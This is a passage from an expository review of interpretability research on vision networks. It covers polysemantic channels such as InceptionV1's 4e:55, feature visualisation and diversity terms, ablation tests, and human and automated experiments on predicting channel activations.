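Channels in layer4 also had a higher index than those in layer3, and most high-index channels had two or three groups. In channel 1680 of layer4, for example, 54 per cent of the patches showed column-like structures and 46 per cent showed foliage or textured backgrounds. Channel 1721, which responded to dog faces throughout, had a lower index.

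The null for S has a basic flaw, because rotating all the vectors together preserves the distances between them, and the silhouette depends only on those distances. The rotated data have the same silhouette as the real data, apart from any variation in how k-means starts. S should therefore be near chance for every channel, which is hard to reconcile with the reported value of 1.000. A more useful null would be a single cloud of points with the same overall spread as the real vectors.

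The other two scores have sounder nulls but do not measure whether the groups are unrelated. A dog-face channel whose patches fall into two breeds would have a high Q, because the breeds have different labels. D is higher when the groups are easy to name, even if the best description of both is "dog". A high index therefore shows at most that a channel's patches have more structure than chance would produce. It does not contradict Dreyer and colleagues' view that most neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 are fairly monosemantic.

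The ranking of channels is also unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, the ranking correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and with 10 patches at 0.21. When the researchers replaced the model that reads the descriptions, the new D scores for 200 channels correlated with the old ones at about 0.21. The measure may also explain part of the difference between the layers, since both the labels and many of the descriptions name whole objects, which later layers are more likely to detect.

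### What the patch swaps establish

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups contain what activates the channel. For ten channels in layer4 with a high index, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same group raised it by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from an unrelated channel lowered it. Placing a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position, and changes to other regions did not produce the increase either.

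These results support the claim that the content of the patches affects the activation. However, swapping in a patch from the channel's other group also lowered the activation. Both groups come from the 50 patches that activate the channel most, so a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to either. The surroundings may be responsible, since a patch of foliage may not fit into a picture of columns, or the other group may activate the channel less. In either case, the result does not show that the channel responds to both kinds of content independently of their surroundings. The researchers also did not report the same swaps for channels with a low index, so it is unclear whether the index predicts the outcome.

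The swaps change the image, so they cannot show how the network computes the response. Two patches could activate a channel through the same upstream units or through different ones.

### Removing one response and sparing the other

Changing the channel's incoming weights is a more direct test. The table compares the earlier channel, which has weights of 4, 2 and 1, to an invented channel that responds mainly to rounded outlines. The cat photograph contains a cat face and an outline, and the car photograph contains a car front and an outline.

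| Weights for cat faces, car fronts and outlines | Photograph | Original activation | Without the cat-face input | Without the outline input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | Cat | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1 | Car | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 4 | Cat | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 4 | Car | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the first channel, removing the cat-face input removes most of the cat response and leaves the car response intact. In the second, removing the cat-face input has little effect on either response, while removing the outline input almost eliminates both. The test should use photographs that the researcher did not use to choose the inputs, because removing the largest contributions to a response always reduces that response on the same photographs.

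The split of channel 1660 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* comes close to this test, and DUNE, Bağcı and colleagues' method, identifies which inputs to remove. Both compare contributions from the previous layer. Two units in that layer may depend on a common property further back, and all features eventually depend on the same pixels, so anyone claiming that features are computed separately should specify the layer at which they separate.

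*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of language models, divides a neuron's weights into parts and removes one at a time. Removing a part that an input did not activate barely changed the neuron's response to that input. In the output, the neuron made the words associated with one part 14 per cent more frequent. This increase rose to 24 per cent when the researchers removed a different part, perhaps because the two had competed. The parts are therefore distinct, but their effects are not completely independent.

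*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines words with two meanings, such as "match". A neuron that responds to both meanings may be responding only to the word itself, much as a channel may respond to an outline that cats and cars share. In GPT-2, removing neurons that prefer one meaning made the model noticeably worse at predicting sentences with that meaning but hardly affected its predictions for sentences with the other. For "match", removing neurons without a preference harmed predictions for both meanings equally. However, the study removed whole groups of neurons rather than one response within a neuron.

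### Whether later layers use both features

A channel's activation does not show how later layers use it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each ResNet-50 channel contributes to the score of the network's top-ranked category, across 50,000 photographs. The paper estimates these contributions by raising the activations in steps from a baseline to their actual values and adding up the effects on the score. Contributions can be negative even though activations after a ReLU cannot, so a strongly active channel may lower the category's score.

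Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. For the category "black widow", they took the two groups most closely linked to it and removed the 2 per cent of channels with the greatest weight. Accuracy fell sharply for black widows but hardly changed for other categories. Across categories, choosing channels by contribution gave more targeted control than choosing them by activation. The experiment removes whole channels, so it cannot separate two responses within one channel. But the same measure could show whether a channel contributes to cat categories on photographs of cats and to car categories on photographs of cars.

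Selectivity alone is poor evidence that a network uses a neuron's response. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes neurons that respond to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, in a network that reconstructs images. The researchers restored the activations of 36 speckle-selective neurons and, for comparison, those of six control sets. Restoring the speckle-selective neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

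Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity requires a large activation for each of two distinct concepts, and it requires that intervening on those activations influence the network's behaviour for both. They state this for positions in a text, but it can also apply to positions in an image. For a channel that responds to cats and cars, a researcher would have to change its activation on photographs of each and observe effects on the cat and car scores.

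A channel can satisfy the definition even if a single property shared by both concepts explains almost all of its behaviour. The invented channel that responds mainly to outlines is strongly active for both cats and cars, and later layers could use that activity to recognise either. It would therefore satisfy the definition if cats and cars count as its two concepts. For this reason, the definition needs to be combined with the tests of separate computation.

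### The dispute over 4e:55

Olah and colleagues argue from the optimised images that 4e:55 responds to cars and cat faces separately, rather than to a property they share. Optimisation adds what raises the activation, so the whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts should be features the channel responds to. If the channel detected some subtle common property, activating it would not require whiskers in one image and shiny metal in another.

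AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* predicts that if the channel detected sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets would activate it and appear in a large set of strongly activating images. According to the article, researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars, but it does not cite any. The set for 4e:55 in *Feature Visualization* also includes foxes, so "only cats and cars" is not quite accurate for this channel.

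The images are good evidence that cats and cars both excite the channel, and the photographs published beside them support this for real inputs. The channel is unlikely to be detecting a broad property such as sleekness, because the images would then probably show a wider range of objects.

The separated images are weaker evidence of separate computation. The diversity term rewards differences between the images, so it may have produced some of the details that distinguish cats from cars. The images may also share properties that are hard to notice. Eyes and headlamps, for example, are both pairs of shiny, rounded spots. Cat legs have no such pair, but they share fur with cat faces. The channel might therefore have two features, paired spots and fur, instead of three, cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. This is speculative, but the images do not exclude it.

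A researcher could test the idea with drawings of paired shiny discs on plain backgrounds and photographs of spectacles, owls and furry animals other than cats. If the discs and spectacles barely activate the channel, paired spots alone do not explain its response to cats and cars. Painting over the headlamps in photographs of cars would show how much the response to cars depends on them.

The upstream test is unusually easy for channel 55 because it is the output of a 1 × 1 filter (block 4e lists these outputs first). Before the ReLU, its value at each position is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations in mixed4d at the same position. A researcher could compute how much each input contributes to the responses to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, remove the largest inputs for one of the three, and measure the responses to the other two on new photographs. Bozoukov trained autoencoders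 on layers mixed4a to mixed4e in *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. If separate autoencoder features for cats and cars both involve 4e:55, that would be further evidence of separate computation.

Olah and colleagues report no intervention on 4e:55, so they have not shown that the standard example of a polysemantic channel meets the definition of Barez and colleagues. A researcher could start by setting the channel to zero, but the scores might change little even if later layers use its responses to both cats and cars, because other channels in the block probably respond to them too. The researcher would need to test many photographs and compare the effect with that of removing other equally active channels.

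## How far the images can be trusted and what people can predict from them

Testing whether a channel's images show distinct features takes a lot of work. People exploring a network often just look at the images and form an idea of what each channel responds to. If the idea is right, it should help them predict how the channel responds to photographs they have not seen. Several experiments have measured how well people make these predictions. Other work has examined whether optimised images excite a unit in the same way as photographs.

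### Predicting which photograph excites a channel more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiments of this kind on hidden channels, using InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activates a channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. The participant tried to pick the strongly activating one using reference images, which were either optimised images or other photographs. Guessing would be right half the time.

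| Participants and channels | Reference images | Diversity term for optimised images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 45 channels | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | Yes | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, 80 channels | One strongly activating | No | 64% | 73% |
| 23 people, 80 channels | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | Yes | 72% | 91% |

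The first ten people scored close to 50 per cent without reference images. Optimised images therefore contain useful information about a channel, but photographs contain more. Participants also answered faster and felt more certain with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did not score significantly higher on channels with especially clear visualisations than on channels chosen at random.

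The questions were about photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that such methods are mainly meant to explain how a network behaves on natural images.

Accuracy was higher with larger sets of images than with single images. With optimised images, it rose from 64 to 72 per cent, but the researchers used a diversity term whenever they showed several of the same kind. The rise could come from that term, the number of images or the weakly activating examples. Accuracy with photographs rose by 18 points without a diversity term, so extra examples may account for much of the gain.

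### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Optimised images should have an advantage in showing which part of a photograph activates a channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people benefit from this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activate a channel and made two copies of each. On one copy they placed a plain square where it reduced the activation most, and on the other they placed it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to birds and not to branches should choose the copy in which the bird is still visible.

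The study covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 50 crowd workers for each type of reference image. With nine optimised images, made with a diversity term, participants were right about 67 per cent of the time. Their scores were almost the same with photographs, or with a mixture of photographs and optimised images. Without any reference images, participants still scored 60 per cent, and always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have scored 63 per cent. The two lead authors scored only slightly higher than the crowd workers on the same task, so carelessness probably does not explain the low scores.

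The experiment therefore gives no sign that optimised images help people identify causes better than photographs do. But each square covered about 16 per cent of the image, which is too large to separate an eye from the face around it. The content of an optimised image may also still cause the activation even if people cannot use it to predict the effect of a square.

### More networks and harder questions

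Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs. They did worse with optimised images in all seven networks tested with them. The other two were vision transformers, for which the researchers found no generally accepted visualisation method. Optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs still worked better. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

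These optimised images also came from a method with a diversity term. The researchers found that no single weight for this term suited all networks, and even two units in the same layer could need different weights. They therefore searched for the largest weight for each unit at which the optimised images still activated it at least as strongly as any photograph did.

This rule avoids comparing the images with an abnormally high maximum, but it can permit a lot of diversity. If a channel's activation is 14 for an optimised image and at most 5 for photographs, the images can lose almost two thirds of their activation and still pass. They can then show weaker facets, but also content that has little to do with the channel. Some of the low scores for optimised images may therefore be due to the setting of the diversity term.

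The researchers then made the questions harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions, by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation. These were still strong examples, since only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs activate a unit more strongly. But accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images, and it also fell sharply with photographs.

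Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder photographs might show a different kind of content from the reference images, but thought this unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks. However, a polysemantic channel could produce a smooth distribution even if the content did differ. If cars activate a channel somewhat less than cats do, photographs of cars could fill the middle of the distribution while the reference images show only cats.

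### What an average accuracy can hide

None of the three studies compared a diverse set of images with an equally large set made without the diversity term, so they do not show whether the term helps people predict activations. The researchers also did not set out to test polysemantic channels, where the term should matter most.

An average accuracy can also hide a missing facet. Suppose a channel responds to cats and cars, half of the questions show each, and the reference images show only cats. A participant who answers every cat question correctly and guesses on every car question will score 75 per cent on average, which is higher than the 72 per cent in the table, without knowing that the channel responds to cars. Borowski and colleagues also took their strongly activating photographs from the top 110 of 50,000, so a weaker facet might not appear in any question.

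A better experiment would use channels for which photographs have already confirmed two unrelated facets. One group of participants would see nine images made with the diversity term, and another nine from separate runs. Scoring each facet separately would show whether the diversity term helps people recognise the weaker one.

### Comparing single units with directions

If mixed responses make a unit hard to predict, people should do better with directions that isolate one kind of content. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this using only photographs in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026). They chose 80 neurons in each of two networks and took the 300 photographs that activate each neuron most. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from its layer's activity on those photographs, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations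 as sums of parts with no negative values. They kept the direction that was most often the most active of the ten.

Participants did a version of the first task with reference photographs for either the neuron or the direction. The researchers recruited 481 people, and 392 of them met their criteria.

| Network | Weakly activating photographs | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
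| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Same or related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Same or related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The choice of categories controls for a flaw in the original task. If the weakly activating photographs all show monkeys and the others do not, a participant can reject a monkey without recognising the feature. Using related categories in both sets makes this shortcut less useful. With this change, the advantage of directions over neurons in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9.

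The same flaw may have exaggerated the advantage of photographs over optimised images in the earlier experiments, because categories are easier to recognise in photographs. In the experiment with covered squares, both copies came from the same photograph, so recognising its category was little help, and photographs had no advantage over optimised images. This result supports the explanation, but the tasks differ in other ways, so it is only a possible explanation.

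The results suggest that isolating one kind of content gives a more coherent set of photographs. They do not show that the method separates all of a neuron's features, because the researchers tested only one of the ten directions for each neuron. Their selection rule probably favoured the most common kind of content, so a weaker facet might be in one of the nine directions they left out. The study did not test whether people would also do better with optimised images of these directions.

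ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same when participants judged neurons, but ResNet-50 scored higher when they judged directions. Colin and colleagues think that ResNet-50 has more superposition, since its directions are spread over more neurons. If so, the finding that newer networks are no easier to interpret may apply to their single units but not to their features.

### Replacing participants with automated measures

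Testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost around 25,000 dollars by the 2023 study's estimate, so researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) averaged the pairwise similarity of the five photographs that most activated a unit or direction. Their main measure of similarity compared the activations that the photographs produced in another network. To check this measure, they used it to answer the questions from the 2023 experiment and compared its choices with people's. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored up to 0.71 for early layers of ResNet-50 and lower for later ones.

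They then applied the measure to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images. Directions found by k-means scored higher than single neurons and features from a simple sparse autoencoder. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because k-means groups images with similar activations, and such images often look alike. A gap between neurons and k-means groups also appeared in untrained networks, so a coherent group of photographs is weak evidence that training produced a distinct feature.

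A later automated version of the prediction task also compares the questions with the reference images by visual similarity. According to Colin and colleagues, its results correlate strongly with those of the 2023 experiment. The results also indicate that networks differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable units they have. Researchers could use such a measure to easily compare sets made with and without a diversity term. But they would first have to check that visual similarity still predicts people's choices for optimised images, which differ from photographs in colour and texture.

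### Whether optimised images take the same path as photographs

An optimised image may activate a unit strongly but in a different way from the photographs it is supposed to explain. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked for this in an ordinary InceptionV1. They chose ten categories at random and made ten images for each category's output unit, without a diversity term. At each layer, they compared the activations from these images with those from photographs of the same category.

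They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. In those layers, for example, an image optimised for an aeroplane category would be no more similar to aeroplane photographs than a photograph of pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

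Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images. Differences in the earliest layers are expected because optimised images have unusual colours and textures. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because channels there respond to parts of objects that a good image should contain. However, the experiment compares activations position by position. Optimised images often repeat an object across the frame, which could lower the similarity even if the same channels are active. The experiment also covers only output units, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller for hidden channels.

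Researchers could apply the same check to each image in a diverse set. If an image shows a channel's car facet, its activations in earlier layers should resemble those of car photographs that excite the channel. A poor match would suggest that the image excites the channel through a different path in the network. Comparing how much earlier activations contribute to the channel would be more informative than comparing whole layers.

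Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images are unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

### What the extremes imply about other images

Geirhos and colleagues also studied what anyone could infer, even in principle, from the images that excite a unit most and least. Suppose, for example, that the input is one number between 0 and 1, and the activation is 0 at the lower end and 10 at the upper end. The activation might stay at 0 until the midpoint and then climb to 10, or it might reach 10 by the midpoint and stay there. Someone who knows only the activations at the two ends can't tell which is true. The safest prediction for the midpoint is 5, which is wrong by 5 in either case.

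They proved a similar result for neural networks in general. For any rule that predicts activations from the two extremes, there is a network with the same extremes on which the rule does no better than always guessing the halfway value. Knowing the extremes does not even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires strong additional knowledge, for example that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

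This result concerns the worst case. It does not contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance, because many units in trained networks may be much more predictable. However, people cannot tell from the optimised image which units those are. The path the optimisation takes may offer a clue. When Geirhos and colleagues optimised a photograph for different units in InceptionV1, units with a straighter path tended to be easier for people to interpret. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

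A diverse set gives more information than the theorem's single maximum because it shows several inputs with high activations. But these are all still extreme examples, and the activation could vary widely between them.

### Images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation treat an image as a source of hypotheses, which other evidence has to test. Olah and colleagues, for example, supported their claim about curve detectors with photographs, drawings, weights and a hand-built replacement. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using optimised images for exploration rather than confirmation, and always combining them with other methods.

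This answers part of the criticism. Participants in the prediction experiments could not test their ideas, but researchers can, and a wrong hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it properly. For example, when the diverse set for a supposed dog-head channel suggested fur instead, the researchers could look for photographs of fur with no heads in them.

But optimised images are worth the trouble only if they suggest useful hypotheses that photographs would not. The prediction experiments did not test whether they do. The diagonal strokes found in Stable Diffusion are an example in their favour, but how often this happens is unknown.

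A hypothesis is also more useful if different people would draw it from the same images. In the 2026 comparison on DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues asked raters to describe what each set of four images had in common, then measured how much the descriptions varied in meaning. The descriptions varied somewhat less for the realistic images from the diffusion method (0.25) than for those from MACO (0.29), whose objective has no diversity term. However, Zhou and colleagues warn that a model of natural images can miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the network, so raters might agree on an incomplete description.

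For a diverse set, the number of images matters in two ways. Suppose each image has a 30 per cent chance of showing a channel's weaker facet and a 10 per cent chance of showing something the channel does not respond to. If the images were independent, the chances for a whole set would be:

| Images in the set | At least one shows the weaker facet | At least one shows an invented facet |
|---|---|---|
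| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | 34% |
| 9 | 96% | 61% |

The percentages are invented, and images in a real batch are not independent because the diversity term pushes them to differ. This can make both real facets and stray eyes more likely to appear, since either makes an image different from the rest.

Researchers can expose an invented facet by checking photographs with the same content, but a missing facet is harder to detect because no image in the set shows it. Larger and more varied sets are therefore useful for exploration, as long as researchers treat every image as a hypothesis and also examine photographs of content that the set does not show.
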